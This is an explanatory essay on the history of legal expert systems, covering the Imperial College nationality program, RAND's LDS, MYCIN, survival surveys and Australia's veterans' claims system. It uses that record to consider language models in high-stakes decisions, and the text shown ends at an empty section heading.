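# What the history of legal expert systems predicts about language models in high-stakes decisions

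## What was a legal expert system, and how did it reach an answer?

A legal expert system is a computer program that applies hand-written legal rules to the facts of a case to reach a result. Researchers, companies and governments built them from the 1970s to the 1990s to answer questions such as whether a person was a citizen or what an injury claim was worth. Most fell out of use, but a few came to decide large numbers of claims. Courts, benefit offices, clinics and law firms now use language models for some of the same work. A language model is trained on large amounts of text and produces its answers as text, without a hand-written set of rules. How useful the record of expert systems is as a guide to language models depends partly on how each kind of program reaches an answer.

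### The parts of an expert system

An expert system applies the knowledge of a specialist, such as a doctor, geologist or lawyer, to the facts of a case, using explicit written rules. *ROSIE* (Sowizral and Kipps, 1985) describes a programming language that RAND, an American research institute, developed for building such systems. The paper divides a rule-based system into a store of facts, a set of rules that each link conditions to a conclusion or an action, and a "monitor" that works out which rules apply and carries them out. The stored rules and facts are usually called the knowledge base, and the monitor is usually called the inference engine.

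Keeping the knowledge base separate from the inference engine lets a programmer correct a rule without changing the engine, and use the same engine for another body of law. Sowizral and Kipps gave the example of a legislature passing many new statutes on defective products. The programmer would insert the new rules and perhaps remove some old ones. In practice, amending the rules proved much more laborious than that.

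Two more parts of the system interacted with the user. One asked for any fact that a rule needed and the system lacked, since few cases arrive with all their facts in the computer. The other could show which rules and facts had led to a legal conclusion, because nobody should have to take one on trust. Programmers could get both parts from a "shell", an expert system with an empty knowledge base that they filled with their own rules.

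### Why law looked easy

The hard part of building an expert system was supposed to be knowledge acquisition, which means getting knowledge out of experts and texts and into a form that a program can use. A geologist, for example, may be unable to state the rules behind a good guess about where to drill. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, argued that the problem of getting knowledge out of experts was "almost entirely absent" in formalising legislation, because statutes are written down and courts record their decisions.

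Much of a statute also has a structure that suits a computer. It defines one legal status in terms of others, and those in terms of still others, until it reaches plain facts such as a date or place of birth. As early as 1957, the lawyer Layman Allen proposed using symbolic logic to draft and interpret legal documents. *AI and Law*, a short history of the field by Rissland, Ashley and Loui, picks out a 1970 law review article by Buchanan and Headrick, who imagined programs that would give legal advice by reasoning from rules, and a 1977 paper by McCarty on TAXMAN, a program for corporate tax law. Buchanan and Headrick had already warned that lawyers also reason by analogy, which rules alone do not capture.

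### One statute as a program

Sergot and Sadri belonged to a group at Imperial College London that wanted to see how far a real statute could be expressed in logic. They chose the British Nationality Act 1981 because it was controversial, fairly self-contained and so new in the summer of 1983 that no court decisions had complicated it. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. The group estimated that the complete Act would need about 500 rules. By December 1983, about 150 of these rules, covering the acquisition of British citizenship, ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

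The rule for citizenship by birth is in section 1(1) of the *British Nationality Act 1981* (1981). In plain words, and as Parliament first enacted it: anyone born in the United Kingdom on or after 1 January 1983, the day the Act came into force, is a British citizen if at least one parent was then either a British citizen or settled in the country. As logic clauses, in a notation slightly tidier than the group's own, the rule looks like this:

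```
acquires_citizenship(X, D, section_1_1) if
    born_in_uk(X) and
    birth_date(X, D) and
    on_or_after(D, commencement) and
    parent(P, X) and
    qualifies(P, D)

qualifies(P, D) if british_citizen(P, D, S)
qualifies(P, D) if settled_in_uk(P, D)
```

Capital letters stand for anything that makes the conditions true together: X is a person, P a parent, D a date and S whichever section confers the status. The "or" in the statute has become two separate clauses for `qualifies`, and either will do. A further clause connects acquiring citizenship with still having it:

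```
british_citizen(X, D, S) if
    alive(X, D) and
    acquires_citizenship(X, E, S) and
    on_or_after(D, E) and
    not ceased_between(X, E, D)
```

The inference engine works backwards through these clauses. It starts from the conclusion being tested, finds a clause that ends in that conclusion, and tries to prove each of the clause's conditions in the same way, until it reaches something it can look up, calculate or ask about. Programmers call this backward chaining. If one clause fails, the engine goes back and tries the next.

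Suppose Clare was born in London on 10 April 1984 to Joan, a British citizen born in Leeds in 1955, and someone asks whether Clare was a British citizen on 1 June 1986. The run below adapts a session that Sergot and colleagues printed about a boy called Peter and his father William, with a mother in place of the father. Like the original, it leaves out the complications of illegitimate and posthumous children.

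1. When was Clare born? The user enters 10 April 1984.
2. Did Clare die before 1 June 1986? No, so she was alive on the date in question.
3. Was Clare born in the United Kingdom? Yes.
4. Does 10 April 1984 fall on or after commencement? The program calculates this for itself, and the user sees no question.
5. Who is Clare's mother? Joan. The engine must now show that Joan was a British citizen on 10 April 1984, so it begins again with the same clauses and a different person.
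6. When was Joan born, and did she die before 10 April 1984? In 1955, and no.
7. Was Joan born in the United Kingdom? Yes, but 1955 is before commencement. Section 1(1) cannot help her, and the engine tries the Act's other routes to citizenship.
8. Did somebody find Joan abandoned in the United Kingdom as a newborn, or did anyone adopt her? No to both.
9. Was Joan a "citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies", the older status that the Act replaced, on 31 December 1982? Yes.
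10. Did Joan have the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971 on that day? Yes. With that status and that right, section 11(1) made people British citizens at commencement.
11. Does the exception in section 11(2) shut Joan out? The engine finds no way to show that it does.
12. Had Joan ceased to be a citizen by 10 April 1984? No. Joan therefore qualifies as a parent.
13. Has Clare since renounced her citizenship, or has the Secretary of State deprived her of it? No.

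The program then confirms that Clare was a British citizen on 1 June 1986 under section 1(1). If Joan had been a foreigner, the program would have checked whether she was settled in the country, then moved on to Clare's father.

No adviser would ask whether a woman had died before giving birth. The question comes up because none of these clauses includes the fact that mothers are alive when they give birth. An adviser also wouldn't ask whether Joan was a foundling, since the rule on foundlings cannot apply to a person born in 1955. The foundling question comes up because the engine tests conditions in the order the programmers wrote them, and the group put little effort into improving that order.

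In exchange, the user could inspect every step. APES, the shell that the group used, let the user reply "why" to a question and "how" to an answer. A user who typed "why" when asked for a parent's name saw the chain from that name up to the citizenship rule. Typing "how" at the end showed the clause behind the conclusion and the facts that satisfied it, and the user could then open each fact in turn.

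A faultless trace shows that the conclusion follows from the clauses, but not that the clauses match the law. The group had no rigorous way to establish that they did, so they worked by trial and error. They added a place to record the section under which a person became a citizen only after finding that section 1(3) depended on it. They also treated parenthood as a fixed fact until they reached section 47, under which a child can become legitimate when its parents marry. Since a man counted as the "father" only of his legitimate children, parenthood needed a date, and every rule that mentioned a parent had to change. Once there were hundreds of rules, whether a change was easy was "largely a matter of luck".

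The program also did nothing to resolve open texture, the uncertainty about whether a general word applies in some cases. The simplest way to handle the Act's "good character" requirement was to assume it was met and print a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." A later review, COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, objects that only courts and tribunals can settle such terms authoritatively, so an answer based on the user's own reading may not be upheld. The objection is fair, though the group had said it was not trying to simulate legal reasoning and never meant the program for real use.

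*What Makes a System a Legal Expert?* (Bench-Capon, 2012) seems to give the best explanation of why the program nonetheless impressed people. The program's questions were about the user's age, birthplace and parents, which almost everybody can answer. Imitations in other areas of law were far less convincing because their questions were technical or vague. In a similar program on trade secrets, the user would have to say whether two companies had been in a confidential relationship, and a user who could answer that would hardly need the program.

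### What the program did with ignorance

Steps 11 to 13 of Clare's case depend on how the engine handles the word "not". To establish that Joan had not ceased to be a citizen, the engine tries to prove that she had. When every attempt fails, it concludes that she had not. This method, called negation as failure, treats as false whatever the program cannot show to be true. It is safe under what logicians call a closed-world assumption, which is that everything relevant and true is either in the knowledge base or can be learned by asking the user.

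Negation as failure works well for exceptions. Drafters of statutes tend to state a general rule and list the exceptions afterwards, and in ordinary life nobody proves that every exception is absent before relying on the rule. Negation as failure also takes little computation. The group reported that programs that reason with ordinary negation in full first-order logic were substantially slower.

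The Act's provision on abandoned babies shows that the method can fit a statute well but can also fail badly. Under section 1(2), when a newborn is found abandoned in the United Kingdom, the law presumes two things "unless the contrary is shown": that the child was born there after commencement, and that at least one parent was a citizen or settled. The method works for the place of birth. If a baby is found on a hospital step in 1984 and nobody knows where she was born, the engine searches for proof of a birth abroad, finds none, and lets the presumption stand. This is the right result, because "unless the contrary is shown" is very nearly a definition of negation as failure.

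The presumption about the parents should fall only if somebody shows that the child had no qualifying parent. A programmer who uses negation as failure for that inner "no" as well gets the wrong result. Because nobody knows who the parents are, the engine cannot show that the child has a qualifying parent, so it concludes that she has none. That conclusion counts as showing the contrary, so the presumption falls and the program fails to find that the child is a citizen, which is the opposite of what the Act intends.

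The Act makes the child a citizen unless someone can show that she has no qualifying parent. The faulty program assumes she has none whenever it can't show that she has one, so it makes her a citizen only if it can show that she has a qualifying parent. The rule exists for children of unknown parents, but the program can't apply it to them because it would have to know who their parents are.

The group fixed this by restating the inner negatives as positive facts that someone could prove. "Not born in the United Kingdom" became "born outside the United Kingdom". "Not born to a qualifying parent" became a claim that neither the identified father nor the identified mother qualified. If either parent is unknown, the claim cannot be proved, and the baby stays a citizen. A complete fix would have needed explicit rules for every way of *not* being a citizen on a given date, and the Act was too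 large for that. The group had the program ask the user instead, and admitted that this was "not entirely satisfactory".

They also noticed something about the statute itself. If the parents later come to light and neither qualified, the child's citizenship ought to lapse, and they could find no provision in the Act for that event. (Parliament has amended section 1 since, but the presumption was still in the *British Nationality Act 1981* as it stood in September 2026.)

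Robert Kowalski, one of the group, later described the general difficulty. A statute may give a list of ways to acquire a status that isn't meant to be complete, but negation as failure treats the list as complete. Kowalski's *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* proposes that programmers declare when they have entered every clause for a condition, and use negation as failure only for those conditions. The Act itself contains a similar declaration in section 37(4), under which nobody can hold Commonwealth citizenship or the status of British subject except under the Act.

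As Bench-Capon points out, the nationality program answered "no" whenever it could not demonstrate citizenship. It gave the same answer for a person who was clearly not a citizen and for one whose family papers had burned. This was harmless in a demonstration, but in a passport office it would put the burden of proof on the applicant because of a default in a programming language. Bench-Capon also shows how one extra clause at the end of a procedure in a small trade secrets program moves the burden from one party to the other.

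### Rules taken from people

At RAND, Donald Waterman and Mark Peterson were building a different kind of program, called LDS, for product liability, the law on injuries from defective products. They focused on how lawyers and insurers handle a claim long before a judge sees it. *Rule-Based Models of Legal Expertise* (Waterman and Peterson, 1980) describes using LDS to study how a change in legal doctrine would alter settlements.

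Part of the system's knowledge base was legal doctrine. One rule, which Sowizral and Kipps reprint, covers a defendant's responsibility for how a customer used a product. It requires that the use was foreseeable and that at least one other condition was met, such as that the use was reasonable and proper, that there was an emergency, or that the defendant had not described how to use the product. The rest of the knowledge base came from practitioners. Waterman and Peterson (1985) report in *Evaluating Civil Claims* that they studied how lawyers and claims adjusters, the insurers' staff who put a value on claims, evaluate product liability cases, and turned their findings into if-then rules.

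The rules were linked in chains, with the conclusion of one serving as a condition of the next. *Models of Legal Decisionmaking* (Waterman and Peterson, 1981) reports that the chain ended in a prediction of how far the case would proceed towards trial and how much, if anything, it would settle for. If one material fact changed, a different chain of rules would apply.

The RAND program thus worked much like Imperial College's, but its rules had a different standing. Anyone who doubted the Imperial group's clause for section 1(1) could check it against the Act, whereas no official text records how an adjuster values a broken wrist. The RAND researchers proposed to ask litigators to review the rules and to compare the program's settlements with real ones, as one would test a theory of human behaviour. A rule could state the law correctly and still fail such a test. It could presumably also pass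 while reproducing a habit among adjusters that the law does not endorse. The RAND researchers also had to extract knowledge from experts, which the Imperial group had avoided by choosing a statute. Rissland and colleagues add that Waterman and Peterson had much the same trouble with vague terms, negation and exceptions as the Imperial group.

### How a language model reaches an answer

The core of a language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers with no clause for section 1(1). Training adjusts these numbers so that the network predicts the next fragment of a text from everything before it. Further training, on sample answers and on scores for better and worse ones, pushes it towards useful replies. Given Clare's story, the model computes a probability for each fragment that might come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the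 answer is complete. Before answering, current models often produce a long stretch of working, and many can search for documents or run other programs, which could include a rule-based system like Imperial College's.

A language model gets its knowledge from statutes, judgments, textbooks, newspapers and a great deal of casual writing, which nobody went through rule by rule. This gives it enormous coverage. The nationality program could deal only with questions its rules covered, and its user had to supply the facts in the form it asked for, whereas a language model will reply to a few untidy sentences about nationality, trade secrets or a broken wrist. It doesn't need a rule to stop it from asking whether Clare's mother was alive at the birth, but nothing in its construction makes it go through the thirteen steps either. It may reach the right answer about Clare without having considered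 whether Joan had the right of abode, and then give the same answer about somebody whose case depends on that point.

Errors in a language model are correspondingly harder to trace. The Imperial program explained an answer by displaying the clauses it had used. A language model explains an answer by generating more text, which may not match the computation that produced the answer. Readers should check the sections it cites against the statute book, but this tests only the answer, not how the model reached it. A wrong clause in a rule-based program gives the same wrong result to everyone in the same position, as the faulty foundling rule would have done, and a programmer who finds it can rewrite it. A language model may answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another, with equal fluency, and there is no single line to correct. Mistakes in the older programs could still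 be hard to notice, since someone who did not already know the law on foundlings would have found nothing odd in a "no".

### Who decides

The harm an error does depends on how the output is used. A high-stakes decision is one that can deprive a person of liberty, income, health care, legal status or a legal claim. Decisions about citizenship and the settlement of injury claims both qualify, but neither the Imperial College program nor the RAND prototype was built to make such decisions. In January 1984 the Imperial group demonstrated its program to Home Office officials who had helped to draft the Act, and the officials were struck by the idea that a program like it might help with drafting.

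A machine can take part in a high-stakes decision to different degrees. In decision support, it informs or recommends and a person decides. A solicitor uses the nationality program this way if she runs Clare's case through it before writing a letter of advice, as does a passport officer who reads its recommendation and then examines the file. In a delegated decision, the machine's output takes effect unless someone intervenes. For example, the program finds no route to citizenship, a refusal is posted, and a person reviews the case only if the applicant complains. The program's clauses could be identical in all three cases.

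The boundary between advising and deciding is less firm in practice. People tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which is known as automation bias. If an officer has two hundred recommendations to review in a day and signs every one, the officer still holds the power to decide, but the result for applicants is much the same as if the program had issued the decisions itself.

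## How many expert systems stayed in use, and why did most stop?

Most expert systems did not stay in use for long. The best evidence comes from business in general. *Early Expert Systems* (Gill, 1995) used a telephone survey to collect detailed information on an important subset of the systems listed in a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems. By 1992, most of them had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive.

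Gill found that the most important causes of the systems' short lives seemed to be managerial: users did not accept the system, the firm could not keep the people who had built it, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed. Bad answers and costs that exceeded savings did not explain why many of the systems were short-lived, and a program could fall out of use within five years even if it did what its builders had promised.

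The catalogue covered commercial applications, so it presumably left out many programs that never worked well enough to sell. This may partly explain why technical failure matters so little in Gill's results. Abandoned systems are also harder to trace by telephone than those still in use. If this affected the figures at all, it probably made the survival rate look higher than it was.

Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal (1995) reached partly similar conclusions in *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success*, using information that an IBM centre had collected from 69 project managers. Systems did better when the developers were good, when users had taken part in development, and when the users were well suited to the system. The quality of the shell, a technical factor, also mattered. But the study measured success by user satisfaction, so it can't show which systems lasted.

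### Why published counts look better

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* is much more positive. It reports a search of publications from those years that found records of 440 expert systems in use, and concludes that such systems had become "indispensable tools for effective management".

Both results can be true because the survey counted systems that someone had described in print as operational. People tend to write about a system when it is new and they are pleased with it. Few write again when it falls out of use, so abandoned systems tended to stay in the count. In addition, 97% of the papers had appeared since 1986, so many of the systems had had little time to fail. As an illustration, if all 440 systems had fared like Gill's group, about 150 would have been thriving five years later.

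Earlier lists have similar weaknesses. Buchanan's *Expert systems* (1986) listed about sixty systems that had reached "field test and routine use", which are very different stages. For *Expert systems in UK business*, D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins approached the organisations most likely to have interesting experience, and said that their survey was not meant to be representative.

Philip Leith, a legal academic in Belfast and a determined critic of the field, gives some worse examples in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010). The team behind DENDRAL, a program for chemists, noted that users did not always report the problems they had solved with it, and took this as one sign of success. Members of the team behind PROSPECTOR, a program for mineral exploration, had to write to a journal to deny that it was a "hundred million dollar success story".

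Neither Gill's study nor the survey of 440 is a sample of legal systems, so Gill's "about a third" is not a survival rate for legal expert systems. The nearest thing to a starting total for law comes from Richard Susskind, a British lawyer who built such systems. In *Artificial Intelligence, Expert Systems and Law*, a paper based on a January 1990 report, he counted about 30 sustained research and development projects worldwide between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s.

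Even that total is hard to use. Susskind divided people in the field into "pragmatists", who wanted to build systems to help solve legal problems in practice, and "purists", who wanted to understand legal reasoning and did not need a working product. Imperial College's nationality program was closer to the purists' work, so it would be unfair to count it as a product that failed to find users. To calculate a success rate, you would first have to decide which projects were meant for practical use, so the record for law consists mostly of individual cases.

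### What became of the legal systems

Susskind and Phillip Capper, a lawyer who had once been a programmer, wrote the Latent Damage System, one of the first legal expert systems on general sale. It dealt with how long a claimant has to sue when the damage was hidden at first, as when a building's foundations crack years after the builders have left. The legislation was only six pages long, but it was dense, and the system also had to account for case law on negligence. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Systems vs. Mindsets*, Susskind described the result as a huge decision tree with over two million paths.

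Butterworths' 1988 advertisement for *Latent Damage Law*, an expert system intended for lawyers, offered two floppy disks and a hardback book for £64.50, and predicted that expert systems would become "a vital element in legal practice". Sales would be poor evidence of use, because Butterworths sold the book and the disks only as a set, and recommended them to anyone thinking of developing artificial intelligence, inside or outside the law. A buyer might have been a solicitor whose client had found cracks in a house, or a researcher who wanted to read how the program was built.

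By 1990, Susskind was reporting that commercial investment in legal artificial intelligence had so far brought low returns, except for document-drafting systems in the United States. Histories still mention the Latent Damage System, and Fenwick Elliott's *AI is about to completely change construction law* treats it as the first use of AI in construction law. Evidence that solicitors relied on it for their clients is much harder to find.

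Bainbridge (1991), in *Computer System To Assist With the Sentencing of Convicted Offenders*, describes CASE (Computer-Assisted Sentencing), a program meant to make magistrates' sentences in England and Wales more consistent. It started with statutory rules and Home Office guidance. A statistical model then rated the possible sentences according to past practice, and the sentence was chosen after a look at the scale of penalties. CASE covered only theft and burglary cases with a single offender. Tata, Wilson and Hutton (1996), in *Representations of Knowledge and Discretionary Decision-Making by Decision-Support Systems*, report that the statistics came from only 600 cases in four courts, and that the part dealing with sentencing law could show whether a sentence was lawful but not whether it was appropriate.

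According to Leith, CASE never got past the demonstration stage. Bainbridge had expected it to free magistrates from remembering the authorities so they could concentrate on matters within their discretion. Leith doubts that remembering the authorities was much of a burden. Research on magistrates' courts in the 1970s had suggested that technical law was not the difficult part of the work, and magistrates who trust their own judgement have little reason to consult a computer about it. Leith's explanation is plausible, but he infers it from what magistrates generally do, not from the reactions of magistrates who had tried CASE.

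Canada is a better test, because judges there had sentencing computers for years. The two systems that Tata and colleagues describe were databases that showed a judge the range of sentences in similar past cases. They made no recommendations, so hand-written rules can't explain why they fell out of use. One system, designed by Anthony Doob and Norman Park, ran for six years in four provinces, but by 1990 only Saskatchewan's was still operating. Doob thought judges had little interest in other judges' current sentences, because Canadian legal tradition gave them no weight and authority on sentencing came from the Court of Appeal. The other system ran in British Columbia from 1987 to 1992. Its IT director blamed a lack of consultation with judges early on and the high cost, including the cost of collecting the data and running a powerful mainframe.

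JURICAS, from Erasmus University in Rotterdam, got further than CASE. *Juricas* (Van der Wees, 1992) dates the prototype to 1982. Seven advisory packages came onto the Dutch market from 1986, and from 1988 customers could also buy the shell and fill it with their own expertise. Two lawyers at a Dutch social security service used the shell to write a program to help process benefit requests, and the service put it into use in May 1991.

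Law firms were a harder market. In *IT in Legal Practice*, Van der Wees and Huysman (1994) called JURICAS one of the very few expert systems that law firms used. Van der Wees worked on JURICAS, so this statement is not independent, and it does not include the number of firms. Almost every Dutch university had a department of computers and law by then, but quite a few of the country's legal expert systems had never left the laboratory. The paper tentatively suggests that firms were reluctant because lawyers were not used to working with automated tools and may have feared more central management. It also suggests that lawyers were put off because they could not bill the hours they spent learning about computers, a problem that even a perfect program would have faced.

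Some evidence suggests that people did use these systems. Van der Wees (1994), in *Maintenance of juricas legal computer advice systems*, complained that old versions of a package could not process cases saved in new versions, and vice versa, a problem that arises only when people have cases to save. Gill found similar maintenance problems in business.

De Mulder, van Noortwijk and colleagues, who developed JURICAS, argued in *Knowledge Systems and Law* that nobody yet had enough empirical knowledge of law to build a true legal expert system. They offered "advice systems" instead, which made sure the user considered every relevant criterion but left the responsibility with the user. This more modest aim may have helped JURICAS get into offices, but JURICAS was not a lasting success. Decades later, in *The Coming of Age of Legal Technology*, van Noortwijk and De Mulder (2022) wrote about JURICAS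 in the past tense and described the popularity of rule-based support systems as "often temporary". They thought document search was probably still the most widely used legal application of computers.

The Alvey programme, a 1980s government scheme to strengthen Britain's computer industry, helped fund much of the British research, including the logic programming at Imperial College. Companies were supposed to turn the research into products. Leith puts the programme's cost at £200 million of public money and almost as much again from industry, though legal expert systems were only a small part of the work this covered. A 1991 evaluation found the programme successful in its organisation, but Alvey's director, Brian Oakley, criticised the government for failing to get industry to take up the results.

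Leith thinks industry was right to leave them alone, because the legal projects met no market need and the other fields were probably no better. He cites areas that Alvey had backed and that were still not central to computing some 25 years later. One of these is natural language processing, the field that has since produced language models, so this example now counts against him. The lack of products was a good reason for a company not to invest in 1990, but it was a poor guide to what the research might lead to.

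### MYCIN and the laboratory test

Medicine inspired many of these projects. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended drugs for blood infections and meningitis. Its developers published what they had learned and made its shell, EMYCIN, widely available. Wyatt, of University College London, credits them with prompting widespread experiments with expert systems in the early 1980s. Leith recalls people arguing at the time that if such programs worked in a field as complex as medicine, they should work in the "easier" field of law.

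MYCIN gave good advice. In a test described in the University of St Andrews' *Case Study*, MYCIN and eight people recommended treatment for ten sample cases. Five of the people were Stanford medical faculty, and the others were more junior. Eight impartial judges scored the recommendations and gave MYCIN the highest score.

Leith reports that the system went unused on the wards. Edward Shortliffe, who had led the work, attributed this largely to experts' freedom to decide how they do their jobs. Doctors did not use a tool unless it directly helped them work the way they wanted.

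The test could not have revealed this problem. It compared recommendations on cases already prepared, whereas a doctor on a ward would have had to stop work, answer the program's questions about the patient, and then decide whether to believe the result. The test also used only ten cases, but even a much larger one of the same kind would have measured only the quality of the advice. People who modeled their own programs on MYCIN were therefore copying one that had an excellent test score but was not in regular use.

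### Did the builders misread their users?

Leith has been part of this dispute since the 1980s. He started a doctorate on legal expert systems, came to think the idea was mistaken, and had to revise his thesis because an examiner thought he had dismissed logic programming too lightly. The revision led to a 1986 article, *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*, which he himself calls strident, and the argument spread to *The Guardian*. He was still angry in 2010, when he wrote that "everyone rushed to the trough".

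Leith argues that law is too unsettled to be captured in rules, and he gives two other main reasons for the failure. The builders concentrated on the machine and never properly studied what their users needed. Academics also fitted their projects to what funders wanted, which in Britain was expert systems. Van der Wees and Huysman repeat his story about a senior figure in the government's programme who thought building a legal expert system was a matter of "getting a group of lawyers off for a weekend together".

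Leith's point about users is probably right. Gill lists lack of acceptance by users among the main causes, and Shortliffe said much the same about MYCIN. Judges in British Columbia found their system unhelpful after its designers had largely failed to consult them. By contrast, the benefits program that two social security lawyers wrote for their own service did go into use. Susskind, one of the best-known builders, was on the other side of the argument from Leith, so his agreement here adds weight. He warned in 1990 that expert systems were too often "solutions looking for problems", and expected many to count as failures because they had not fitted into the organisations they were built for.

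Still, two of Gill's causes, the loss of developers and a change in priorities, can end a system that its users like. Susskind gives a longer list of obstacles. Few people knew both law and computing, and experts were reluctant to give up hours they could have billed to clients. There was no established method for building a legal expert system or checking its quality, and no court had decided who would be liable if its advice caused a loss. Leith agrees that liability was an obstacle and thinks it helped deter companies from selling legal advice systems to the public.

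His argument about funding is weaker. It may explain why Britain produced so many prototypes without an intended customer, but it does not explain why systems in general fell out of use. If easy public money had been the main reason, commercial systems should have lasted, and most of those in Gill's study did not. MYCIN and the Dutch systems that stayed in the laboratory were not part of Alvey. Grants may have worsened one of the problems Gill found, because developers are likely to leave when the money runs out and often nobody else has the job of maintaining the program. This is a guess, since Gill studied commercial systems.

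Leith also claims that there were no real successes. He says that any supposedly working legal expert system will turn out, on a close look, to be unused, over-promoted and not much different from a list of boxes to tick. The last criticism makes his claim hard to disprove, because the systems people use are often simple, and a critic can always say that a simple system is not a proper expert system. Leith dismisses the question-and-answer pages of NHS Direct, the British health advice service, as a decision tree, but by Susskind's account the Latent Damage System was also a decision tree.

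Alastair Morrison, who had written a thesis on AI and law but lost some of his enthusiasm, reviewed the field in the Society for Computers and Law's *W(h)ither AI and Law?* (2004). He thought the more sophisticated research was unlikely to produce anything practical in the foreseeable future, but noted that the Australian government and large London law firms were using plain rule-based systems.

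Some of the builders have conceded a lot. Leith quotes Kowalski, of the Imperial College group, admitting in 2001 that programmers were not convinced they should give up conventional languages for logic programming. A contributor to LawNext's *Practical Artificiality*, who entered legal technology in the 1980s expecting expert systems to transform legal services, writes, "We were mostly wrong." Susskind concedes less. In a later blog post, he says the original aim was to make scarce legal knowledge easier to get, and that online advice and document-drafting services now do this, even if they are not built as expert systems. This is a reasonable defence of the aim, but it gives up the claim that expert systems would achieve it.

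Buyers had little help telling a useful system from a useless one. Susskind called for a method of evaluating legal expert systems in 1987, but when Morrison attended the field's main conference in 2003, researchers were still presenting early work on one.

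## What did the successful systems have that the others lacked?

Morrison noted in a 2004 review that the Australian government was using plain rule-based systems. One of them, the Compensation Claims Processing System, is unusually well documented because its developers described it in detail and government auditors examined it repeatedly. The software company SoftLaw began building it in 1992 for Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs, which pays pensions to veterans whose service caused an illness or injury, and to the families of those whose service caused their death.

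### Veterans' claims before the program

*CCPS*, the developers' own 1994 paper (Burgess, Cremen and colleagues), describes a department in serious trouble. A claim went through at least nine stages, usually with a different officer at each, and nobody was responsible for the whole claim. The department aimed to decide claims within 180 days but missed that target for most. Claimants who appealed commonly waited up to three years for a final answer.

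The result also depended on which office handled the claim. Acceptance rates across the six offices ranged from 55% to 68% for disability claims and from 42% to 63% for death claims. Differences in population or geography did not explain the gaps. Claimants appealed more than 30% of decisions, and about 40% of those appeals changed the decision. Veterans' groups readily admitted that they advised people to hold evidence back for the appeal.

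Yet the claims were very similar. In a survey of 500 of them, 17 medical conditions accounted for 60% of claims and 43 conditions for 80%. In almost 90%, the claimant said that military service had led the veteran to start smoking and that smoking had caused the condition. But the department had no guidelines on these recurring questions, so officers treated each claim as if it were the first of its kind.

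The department therefore had to write a policy before SoftLaw could program it. It produced "Statements of Principle" for 130 of the most commonly claimed conditions, each listing the circumstances in which the condition would count as a result of service. For hepatitis B, these included having been a prisoner of war of the Japanese, and having received a transplant of an organ that had not been adequately screened, as treatment for a condition caused by service. The program broke the transplant circumstance into questions that an officer could answer: whether the veteran had had a transplant, whether it came before the hepatitis, which illness had made it necessary, whether that illness resulted from service, and whether the organ had been adequately screened.

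### Chains of conditions

The law required the department to look for every possible ground for accepting a claim, including grounds the veteran had not raised. This was difficult because one condition can cause another. Suppose a veteran claims for pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas.

1. The Statement for pancreatitis accepts gallstones as a cause, provided that the gallstones resulted from service.
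2. The Statement for gallstones accepts cirrhosis of the liver as a cause, again provided that the cirrhosis resulted from service.
3. Before rejecting the claim, the officer must therefore rule out the possibility that service caused cirrhosis, which caused gallstones, which caused the pancreatitis.

For some conditions, an officer in theory had to investigate more than seven other conditions. Some causal chains also included a treatment or an accident. Steroid drugs can cause high blood pressure, so the officer had to find out which illness the drugs were for and whether service had caused it. A veteran with a nerve problem in the wrist might have injured the wrist in an epileptic fit, in which case the claim depended on the cause of the epilepsy.

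The program mapped all these paths and did not let an officer reject a claim until the officer had dealt with each one. It collected the open questions into a questionnaire for the veteran's doctor. Accepting a claim was much quicker, because one good path was enough and officers could choose which to try first. SoftLaw's design therefore made rejecting a claim more work than accepting it, which suited a law meant to favour the claimant. In the nationality program, by contrast, a "no" could simply mean that information was missing.

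The department issued the Statements on paper before the program was ready and told officers to follow them. According to Burgess and colleagues, acceptance rates then varied more between offices. They blame the chains, which were too complex to follow by hand. Perhaps some offices traced them further than others. The developers had an obvious interest in this explanation and give no figures for it, but it is plausible. If it is right, a clear written policy can make decisions less consistent when it is too complicated for people to apply unaided.

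### What the auditors found

The 1994 paper reported that the program had allowed the department to cut its target time from 180 days to 28, but these figures are targets, not measured times. Staff savings of more than A$3 million a year were also only expected, since some offices were not yet using the program fully.

The Australian National Audit Office's *Review of Veterans' Appeals Against Disability Compensation Entitlement Decisions* (2001) reports that first decisions took an average of 157 days in 1991–92 and 102 days in 1995–96, the program's first full year. The average later fell to about 73 days. The inflation-adjusted cost of a first decision fell from A$993 to about A$530 over the 1990s, though the auditors warned that the earlier figure was an estimate. The department was also handling more claims, about 54,500 in 1999–2000 compared with 39,300 in 1991–92. The program arrived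 about a year late and cost more than A$7 million to develop, roughly double the earlier estimates.

The improvement was large but fell well short of the 28-day target. By 2001 the department's target was 75 days.

The evidence on consistency is thinner. An audit in 1996–97 found that acceptance rates in different states had moved closer together for some disabilities, but differences remained and the department still needed to find out why. The developers had also hoped for a dramatic fall in appeals. The share of decisions that went to the Veterans' Review Board, the first outside body to hear appeals, fell by almost 20% after 1993–94, apart from one year when it jumped. It fell partly because the department reviewed more of its own decisions before they reached the Board. A better program for first decisions could not change the fact that appeals were free, that claimants could bring new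 evidence at any stage, and that legal aid helped to pay for medical reports at the highest level of review.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from the program. In 1994 the government set up an independent panel of five medical experts, the Repatriation Medical Authority, to issue the Statements, and made the Statements binding on the department, the Review Board and the tribunal above it. An audit in 1992–93 had criticised the department's policy for mostly following whatever the appeal bodies decided. The department also introduced a new guide to pension rates and stronger quality checks at about the same time. The widening gaps under the paper Statements are some evidence that the software mattered, but those Statements were not yet binding on anyone outside the department, so the comparison does not isolate the software's effect.

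The binding Statements still left some questions to human judgement. The auditors describe a widow whose husband, a merchant seaman in the Second World War, had died of cirrhosis. The Statement set a threshold of 150 kilograms of alcohol within ten years, and he may well have drunk that much. But only two short periods in Australian coastal waters counted as service, and the Review Board had to decide whether they were connected to his drinking. It decided that they were not.

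### Keeping the program going

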